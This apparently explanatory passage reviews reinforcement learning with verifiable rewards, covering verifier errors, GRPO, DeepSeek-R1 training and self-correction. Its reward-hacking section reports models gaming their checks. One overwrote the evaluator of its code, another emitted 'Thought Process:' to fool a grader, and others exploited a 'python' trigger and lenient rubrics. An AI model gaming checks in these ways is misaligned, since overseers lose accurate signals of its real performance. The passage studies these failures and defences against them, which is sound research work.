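Lean can also accept a proof that doesn't solve the intended problem. In an early formal version of one combinatorics problem, the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof was enough. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug meant that a command called `apply?` could report success when the kernel had not checked the theorem in the normal way. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 involved this bug.

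A simple test can catch many contradictory assumptions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and running the proof again. If the proof still works, it didn't depend on the conclusion. The researchers added this test after a formalization with contradictory assumptions passed an earlier check of its meaning.

### Inspecting a simulated environment

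To train or test an agent, developers can build a simulated website, desktop or company database, let the agent act in it, and have a program inspect the result. τ-bench does this for customer service. In one of its tasks, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable airline ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the booking database unchanged. But an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks.

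In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error in 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. In 16 of them (10.7%), the agent had actually succeeded. One agent correctly listed which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. There were five, but the checker in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, marked the answer wrong. Another seven failures came from broken tasks, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

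These were audits of benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how such errors affect an agent trained with rewards from the same kind of checker.

### How errors affect training

Calling a reward verifiable doesn't say how reliable it is. A whole-number answer to a contest problem is easy to check, but a change to a large program is much harder. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability $a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $b$. Correct responses then earn $1 - b$ on average and wrong ones earn $a$, so the average advantage of being correct is

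$$J = 1 - a - b.$$

Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $J$ was 0.50.

If the errors are random, a lower $J$ mostly makes training slower. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, a Qwen model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on those problems with rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. This tolerance may not be typical, because a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, and some Qwen models have improved even with random rewards.

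Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted wrong responses if they contained "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

It also matters whether the same trick works on many questions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the rate of wrongly accepted answers fixed and varied how many questions the same trick worked on. The model learned to exploit the trick more when it worked on more questions. A verifier that is wrong 1% of the time may therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on what causes the errors.

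### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. A model can do this without intending to cheat. If one rollout in a thousand happens to exploit a flaw in the verifier, it receives the full reward, and training makes similar rollouts more likely.

In an extreme case that Gupta and Joshi summarize, Wu and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on programming problems in an environment where it could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. At first the model failed to overwrite the evaluator and tried less often, but later it succeeded. It ended up hacking the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems.

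A developer who looked only at the reward in a case like this would think training was going well. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that a developer can't tell which responses are hacks even from complete training records, because all the information about correctness in them comes from the verifier. Identifying the hacks requires an independent check, such as tests kept out of training or a careful reading of some responses. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task that also had an exact check for comparison. Training with an overly lenient verifier lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, though the loss wasn't always statistically significant.

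Rajan cites evidence that models that learn to hack rewards in production coding environments can start to misbehave in other ways too.

Developers can look for flaws in the verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many unusual responses to see whether it accepts any that it shouldn't. Developers can also keep the evaluator where the model can't modify it. For a group of tool-use tasks, closing loopholes in the graders cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing genuine success.

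Adding more tests is another way to keep wrong solutions from passing, but bad tests make correct solutions fail. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests failed on the correct fix. Running each new test on a known correct solution catches this problem.

Wu and colleagues identified a pattern in Phi-4-mini's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and during training they reduced the credit for rollouts in which the pattern was strong. The hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The model still hacked the evaluator about twice as often as it solved a problem. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy that had been shown to work against every kind of verifier error, and researchers had tested most defences against hacking on only one task or a few models.

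### Rewarding the answer or the steps

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. An outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, gives this solution full credit. It gives no credit to a derivation that is correct until a slip in the last line makes the answer wrong. A process reward scores individual steps, so it can penalize the crossing out and credit the correct steps in the derivation.

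In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made an influential case for process rewards in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to MATH problems and trained a verifier on them. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for about 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a verifier trained on final answers. But they used these verifiers only to choose between finished solutions. A verifier that works well for this can still fail as a training reward, because training pushes the model towards responses the verifier overrates.

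DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, either to score outcomes or to score individual reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek did use reward models for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer use could lead to hacking. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

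DeepSeek also tried process rewards and gave them up for three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps.
- A model that scores the steps leads to reward hacking, and retraining it adds to the cost.

The company presents this as its own unsuccessful attempt, which doesn't show that process rewards can't work. But other researchers have seen the third problem too. In an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, also covered in Gupta and Joshi's review, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model supplied the reward.

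A formal checker avoids some of these difficulties. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*VeriLogic*, 2026) trained models to decide whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given a set of facts and rules. The model writes a case for each of the three answers, and Lean checks a formal proof in the cases for "true" and "false". Each case gets its own reward, which affects only the tokens in that case, and the whole response gets another for its final answer. A response with a wrong answer can therefore still get credit for a valid proof.

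The average gain over the best competing method was 1.83% for Qwen3-8B, 6.39% for Qwen3-4B and 5.00% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the gain may come from extra computation after training, because the full method lets the model repair a rejected proof up to three times. The method also depends on translating each problem into Lean, which is much easier for a logic puzzle than for most reasoning.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, reward the overall shape of the reasoning without checking any step. Their software groups steps that do similar work, such as planning or calculating, and draws a link between two groups whenever a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

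$$\frac{C}{2} + \frac{1}{1 + L},$$

where $C$ measures how often groups linked to the same group are also linked to each other, and $L$ is the average number of links on the shortest route between two groups. The reward is therefore highest for a compact, well-connected network.

Qwen3-4B averaged 64.51% on four mathematics benchmarks before training, 72.16% after training with the reward for the shape of its reasoning, and 71.66% after training with a reward for correct answers. The two rewards differed by only half a point, and the answer-based reward did slightly better on AIME 2025. The shape reward also doesn't prevent a model from learning to write reasoning that is well connected but makes no sense. Because random rewards have also improved some Qwen models, the gain doesn't show that rewarding the shape of the reasoning caused the improvement.

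### Tasks without a single right answer

Many questions have a right answer that can be worded in many ways, so developers often have a language model compare the response with a reference answer. DeepSeek found this method robust against hacking when the answers were short and well defined, but later tests found serious weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, found that responses containing only a symbol such as a colon, or only a stock phrase for starting to reason, fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. When Zhao's team trained a model with a vulnerable grader, 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

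Another approach computes the reward without a grader. The software places the reference answer after the model's reasoning and measures the probability the model assigns to it. A higher probability gives a higher reward. In tests of one such method, RLPR, on general questions, this reward had about a 90% chance of ranking a correct response above an incorrect one, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier. But the reward can be too low when a correct answer is worded differently from the reference.

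Proofs in ordinary language are harder for a program to check, because two correct proofs may share almost no sentences. A grader can instead mark each proof against a scheme, as examiners do in mathematics olympiads, and some models learn to grade their own proofs. This avoids translating the problem into Lean, but the grader has to notice every missing case and unjustified step. If it doesn't, training rewards a proof with hidden gaps as much as a complete one.

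For essays, medical advice and other open-ended responses, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A rubric for explaining opportunity cost might give two points for defining it as the value of the best alternative given up, one for an example, and none for repeating the question. A grader decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward depends on the total. A rubric makes the judgement more specific, but the scores are still only proxies for what the developer wants, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

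*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak grader agreed with a panel of reference models on 76% to 82% of judgements, and the stronger one agreed on 92%. On medical questions, about 39% of the criteria that the weak grader newly credited to the model were credited wrongly at first, rising to about 65% by the end of training. The same pattern appeared in models with 7 billion, 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't prevent it.

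The strong grader showed no such rise. But when other models compared the responses without the rubric, they still chose the original model's on 78.4% of the prompts. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a more accurate grader can't fix a rubric with the wrong criteria.

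## How rewarding correct answers changes the model

A verifier gives each rollout a number, which the training algorithm uses to update the model's parameters. DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it introduced in 2024. Many later methods are variations on GRPO.

### One training step

A training step has four parts:

1. The model writes a group of rollouts for each question in a batch.
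2. The verifier checks every rollout and gives it a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The software calculates each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the average for its group.
4. The software changes the parameters slightly. Every token in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage becomes less probable.

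For a rollout with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's rewards are.

Suppose the model writes 16 rollouts for a question and 4 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The four positive advantages add up to 6.93, and the twelve negative ones cancel them exactly.

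Rare results get more weight. If only one of the 16 rollouts is correct, it has an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one has −0.26. If 15 are correct, the wrong one has −3.87.

For the fourth part, the software moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}),$$

added up over all the rollouts. Here $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$, and $o_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, is the direction that raises the token's log-probability fastest. A negative advantage reverses it. The same parameters produce the answers to every question, so practice on one problem can change how the model approaches others.

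Researchers call this kind of update a policy gradient. The original version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Course slides from the University of Washington describe it as the same rule with the reward in place of the advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong rollouts would not change the model under that version. Subtracting the group's average reward allows wrong rollouts to change the model too.

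### The full objective

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the quantity that GRPO maximizes as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta D\right].$$

The symbol $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$. The two sums average over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts in the group, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over questions.

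The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability under the parameters that generated the rollout. The two sets of parameters differ because developers make several updates from one set of rollouts. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model once per batch, so the model had changed 15 times by the last batch. For the first batch the ratio is 1, and the rule is the same as the simple policy gradient above.

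Clipping limits how far one set of rollouts can push a token's probability. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. If the rollout was correct, raising the probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further. If the rollout was wrong, the same is true of lowering it below 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, training can still correct a probability that has moved the wrong way, such as one that has fallen to 0.05 in a correct rollout.

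In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, a very loose limit. A token could become 11 times as probable before clipping took effect, and clipping did not limit how far its probability could fall. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a lower value can block the learning signal from many tokens, while a higher one can make training unstable.

The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a saved copy of the policy. For each token, the penalty is

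$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1.$$

The penalty is zero when the two models give the token the same probability. If the current model gives it twice the reference's probability, the penalty is about 0.19, and if it gives half, about 0.31. The weight $\beta$ scales the penalty, and DeepSeek set it to only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to where it started.

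Clipping comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm. PPO calculates advantages with a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. This network is usually about as large as the policy, and the reward is hard to predict when a chain of thought may later overturn its earlier steps. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of this prediction. When DeepSeek compared the two on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly as well after tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it takes less computation and is easier to run.

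### Learning from correct answers only

A simpler family of methods, called expert iteration, finds good solutions through a process that takes a lot of computation, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats. STaR, from 2022, applied a similar idea to chains of thought. The model writes solutions, the software discards those with wrong answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* describes such methods as policy gradient on positive examples. In the group of 16 rollouts above, STaR would train on the four correct ones and ignore the other twelve.

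The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" came later, from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that Lambert and colleagues published in November 2024.

### Questions that teach nothing

If all 16 rollouts are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Apart from the reference penalty, the group then has no effect on the model. (The formula would divide zero by zero in these cases, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator.)

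If the model solves a question with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$. This is almost 100% for $p = 0.5$, about 81% for 0.1 or 0.9, and 15% for 0.01 or 0.99. At 0.001 it is 1.6%, so the model would write about 1,000 rollouts, on average, for each group it can learn from.

The best questions are therefore ones that the model sometimes solves, and they change as it improves. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, keeps drawing questions until it has a full batch of groups that contain both right and wrong answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) dropped groups with identical rewards without replacing them. They also permanently removed any question once the model had solved it at least 90% of the time. Tested separately, each change raised the projected plateau in accuracy.

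A weak base model may have too few questions of this kind. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their responses became repetitive as they got longer. Factors other than size also matter. Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had pretrained for mathematics, reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after about 10,000 updates, while the ordinary fine-tuned version scored 7.9%.

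Developers can improve the starting point for reinforcement learning by mid-training, which is further pretraining on material similar to the tasks ahead. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives two reasons to do this. The model must sometimes succeed to learn anything from rewards, and a better starting point leaves a smaller change for reinforcement learning to make.

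### One reward for thousands of tokens

Suppose a model writes 3,000 tokens following a wrong approach, then switches to a correct one and solves the problem in another 1,000. GRPO gives all 4,000 tokens the same advantage, so it reinforces the wrong approach as much as the correct one. If the final answer is wrong, it also discourages any correct steps. Working out which tokens contributed to the result is called the credit assignment problem.

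Comparing many rollouts partly solves this problem. In the group with 4 correct rollouts, suppose the model substitutes its answer back into the question in 3 of the correct ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The advantages of those nine rollouts add up to $3 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.58$, or about +1.7, so the habit becomes more probable. If the model also restates the question in all 16 rollouts, their advantages add up to zero. A habit becomes more probable only if it appears in a larger share of correct rollouts than of wrong ones. With 16 rollouts, that difference could easily be luck, but chance differences tend to cancel out over thousands of questions.

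*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* tries to improve how a model chooses the tokens that matter most. The method first trains a model with DAPO, then trains a second model from the same base, using the first as a guide. In one of every 16 rollouts, the guide replaces tokens to which the new model assigns a much higher probability than the guide does. The method discards the guided rollout if the answer is wrong, and stops using the guide after 60 steps. The paper reports higher accuracy in fewer steps than DAPO on two Qwen models. But those steps don't include the run that produced the guide, so the method makes most sense for a developer who already has a guide.

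### How much information a reward carries

Grading a rollout as correct or wrong gives at most one bit of information, however many tokens the rollout contains. It gives less when the result is predictable, about 0.81 bits if the model is right 25% of the time and 0.08 bits if it is right 1% of the time. In supervised fine-tuning, the model can learn from every token of the example.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines, 2025) estimates that models absorb about 1,000 times less information per token from reinforcement learning than from supervised learning when rollouts are thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, trained on about 5.3 million rollouts, whose rewards would total less than 700 kilobytes at one bit each.

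If training adds so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. The researchers tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of extra ones. Each large matrix $W$ becomes $W + \gamma BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a constant. At rank 1, the smallest size, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means training about 3 million parameters instead of 8 billion.

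Training with rank-1 LoRA worked as well on MATH problems as training all the parameters. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. In a larger test on Qwen3-8B, LoRA and full training followed almost identical curves, and the chains of thought grew longer in both. This is good evidence that the training needs little storage capacity, but a small change to the parameters can still have large effects on the model's behaviour.

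It is still puzzling that so few bits of reward help so much. For comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of storage capacity for each token of its pretraining data. *How Can LLM RL Work* suggests that pretraining supplies many bits about predicting text, most of which have little to do with solving a given task, while each bit of reward is about whether the model succeeded. It also notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. The post calls its explanation speculative and includes no experiment of its own. The explanation fits the LoRA results, though, and it would account for why reinforcement learning works on a strong base model but could not teach a language from scratch.

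### R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the clearest published test of what these rewards do on their own. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped supervised fine-tuning because its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. The prompt template describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part inside its own pair of tags, but includes no advice on how to reason.

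The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags properly. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Questions per step | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 16 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 |
| Weight of the reference penalty | 0.001 |
| Maximum response | 32,768 tokens up to step 8,200, then 65,536 |
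| Length of training | 10,400 steps |
| Hardware | 512 H800 processors for about 198 hours |
| Estimated cost | $202,000, at $2 per processor-hour |

The cost doesn't include pretraining the base model, which was far more expensive. Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining.

Pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised accuracy to 86.7%. On MATH, the model soon reached 90% to 95% on the easier problems, and its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run. DeepSeek removed pretraining text that shared long word sequences with the test questions, but acknowledges that paraphrases may have remained. The finished R1 scored 75% on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training, so leaked answers can't explain most of its ability.

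The average response also grew steadily, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. This probably happened because rollouts in which the model checked its work or tried another approach were correct more often, so training made those habits more common. DeepSeek highlights one passage where the model did this as an "aha moment". Accuracy and response length both jumped when the token limit doubled at step 8,200, which suggests that the old limit had cut off some useful reasoning.

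R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. Neither problem made an answer wrong, so the reward didn't penalize them.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek built R1 to keep this ability in a model that people would want to use. It went back to the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. The developers collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, and another model used those as examples for rewriting more. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on thousands of these "cold-start" examples.
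2. The first round of reinforcement learning used the same kinds of checks as R1-Zero, plus a reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. The resulting model wrote several solutions to each of many problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. The developers added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set.
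4. A second round of reinforcement learning combined checks of reasoning problems with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The table shows scores for R1-Zero and for the model after each of these stages. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another model to compare the quality of the tested model's responses with those of a competitor.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
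|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 1534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 1687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 1746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 2029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The finished R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. It scored lower on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The extra stages mainly improved programming, instruction following and style. R1's first-person style of reasoning comes partly from the annotators, and DeepSeek warns that it may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

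### Distillation into small models

DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples from stage 3 to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with no reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, the version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, the 7-billion version 55.5% and the 32-billion version 72.6%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, to test whether a small model could do as well by learning from rewards as by distillation. It scored 47.0% on AIME, about 26 points below the distilled model of the same size, and also did worse on MATH, GPQA Diamond and a programming benchmark.

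The information argument helps explain the gap. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and each token shows the small model what a stronger model wrote at that point. When a model imitates its own correct rollouts instead, it learns nothing new from most of the tokens, which may be why *How Can LLM RL Work* finds that method weaker than reinforcement learning. Distillation still requires someone to train the stronger model first. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is an economical way to make good small models, but that exceeding the best existing abilities may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

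### Effects on other tasks

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics. One version of each learned from rewards on 48,000 problems, and another imitated 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Reinforcement learning improved both models at mathematics. On many other tasks, though, the same training improved one model and made the other worse.

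Training the models to imitate another model's solutions was riskier. Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some, probably because the solutions came from a model closely related to Qwen. Distillation may therefore work best when the teacher and student models already write in similar ways.

The researchers also compared the Qwen model's solution methods before and after reinforcement learning. In one programming question, the model had to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given number of positions apart in a list. The base model used three methods in 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search in all 16. Across 240 questions, the average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

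### Corrections to GRPO

GRPO's objective divides each rollout's total by its length, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Suppose two wrong rollouts each have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 1,000 tokens while the other has 10,000. Each token in the short rollout gets a push of −0.00058, and each token in the long one gets a tenth of that. This bias favours short answers when they are correct, but a model that often fails can learn to make its wrong answers longer.

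Zichen Liu and colleagues pointed this out in 2025 and proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. Dividing by length may have caused some of the growth in response length that people had read as a sign of better reasoning. It is hard to say whether this applies to R1-Zero, because the objective in *DeepSeek-R1* is written in terms of whole responses and doesn't show the division by length.

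DAPO makes a related correction by giving every token in a group the same weight. It also removes the reference penalty and raises the upper clipping limit, typically to 0.28, while leaving the lower one at 0.2. The upper limit mostly restrains unlikely tokens. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, whereas one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Raising the upper limit helps the model keep trying unusual steps, so its rollouts don't all become alike.

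Khatri and colleagues tested many of these choices under the same conditions. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group, dividing by that of the whole batch and not dividing at all gave similar results, so removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, seems to matter little. Changing the clipping method mattered more. With ordinary clipping, the model stops learning from a token once it passes the limit. A method called CISPO caps the token's weight instead, so the model still learns from it. CISPO clearly beat DAPO's method in the first tests.

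Numerical precision also had a large effect. Developers use one program to write rollouts quickly and another to train the model, and they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the projected maximum accuracy from 52% to 61%. *How Can LLM RL Work* suggests that a pretrained model is so finely tuned that even a small systematic error makes it worse, whereas older game-playing systems had much less existing ability to damage. The sensitivity has limits, however, since Khatri and colleagues got their best results when they let the training run up to eight updates ahead of the program writing the rollouts.

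### Returns to training compute

Developers have rapidly increased the computation they spend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for its o3 model as for o1. To predict what such increases achieve, Khatri and colleagues ran experiments totalling more than 400,000 processor-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the results with the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

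In this formula, $R(C)$ is accuracy after an amount of compute $C$, and $R_0$ is accuracy at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, not an advantage. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 30% accuracy, has a ceiling of 60% and makes half of that gain in the first 2,000 processor-hours, with $B = 1$. Its accuracy would be 45% after 2,000 hours, 50% after 4,000, 54% after 8,000 and about 57% after 16,000, so each doubling of training time adds less than the one before.

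The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 processor-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Developers can use such curves to compare methods without running each one to the end. Early results alone can mislead them, because some methods that looked better at first levelled off at lower performance.

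Larger batches and longer responses both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model helped most. A Llama model with 17 billion active parameters passed the smaller model's final accuracy with a sixth of the training compute. Most other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. When the researchers undid the changes in ScaleRL one at a time, even undoing the clipping method or the more precise numbers made little difference to the ceiling, although each had seemed important on its own. The remaining changes apparently made up for the missing one.

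These ceilings apply to one model, one training recipe and one collection of mathematics problems. The 1,000 test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the curve is weak evidence about other skills.

Cheng and colleagues tested such predictions on a wider range of tasks in October 2026. They fitted both the curve above and a straight line, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount, to the first 200 steps of training. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, following the first curve. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning.

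The straight line can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. But a short run may look the same whether accuracy is close to its limit or far from it, so a developer who sees steady gains can't tell how much more accuracy further training would add.

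## Checking, correcting and searching within a chain of thought

A long chain of thought is useful partly because the model can find a mistake in it and try something else. Self-verification means that the model checks its own step or answer. Backtracking means abandoning a failed approach and starting another. Self-correction means replacing a wrong step or answer with a right one without outside help. Search means trying several possibilities until one works.

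The earlier chain about two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21 contains all four. The model multiplies 4 by 6 and compares the result with 21, which is verification. It then drops 4 and 6, which is backtracking. When it reaches 3 and 7, it has corrected itself. If it had moved on to 2 and 8 and stopped there, it would have backtracked without correcting itself. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) similarly labels a reasoning step that finds a failure as verification and the change of course after it as backtracking.

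A model can have one of these skills without another. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a model that DeepSeek trained to write mathematical proofs. During training, the model could repair a proof when a separate grader pointed out the flaws, but when judging its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even if the flaws were easy to find. The finished model had the opposite problem on the hardest questions, where it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs but couldn't fix them.

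### When checking is easier than solving

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Checking it takes three small calculations. Finding it could take far longer, because there are 24 orders for the numbers, 64 choices of three operations and 5 ways to place the brackets. That makes 7,680 expressions, though many are equivalent. A model that guesses badly can still solve the puzzle if it reliably detects when it has reached 32.

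Checking an answer isn't always easier than finding it. Suppose a model counts the prime numbers below 1,000 and gets 167. The right answer is 168, but nothing about 167 looks wrong, and the obvious way to check it is to count again. The model may then repeat its mistake.

Even when a check works, the model may do harm by acting on it. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability $p$, and its second look fixes a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $b$ of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

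$$(1-p)f - pb.$$

If a model's self-checking fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains two percentage points, but one that starts at 90% loses seven. A more accurate model therefore needs more reliable checks to benefit from them.

### Why prompting for corrections failed

In 2023 many researchers hoped that simply asking a model to review its answers would improve them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models without reasoning training. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, then answered again with the review in its input.

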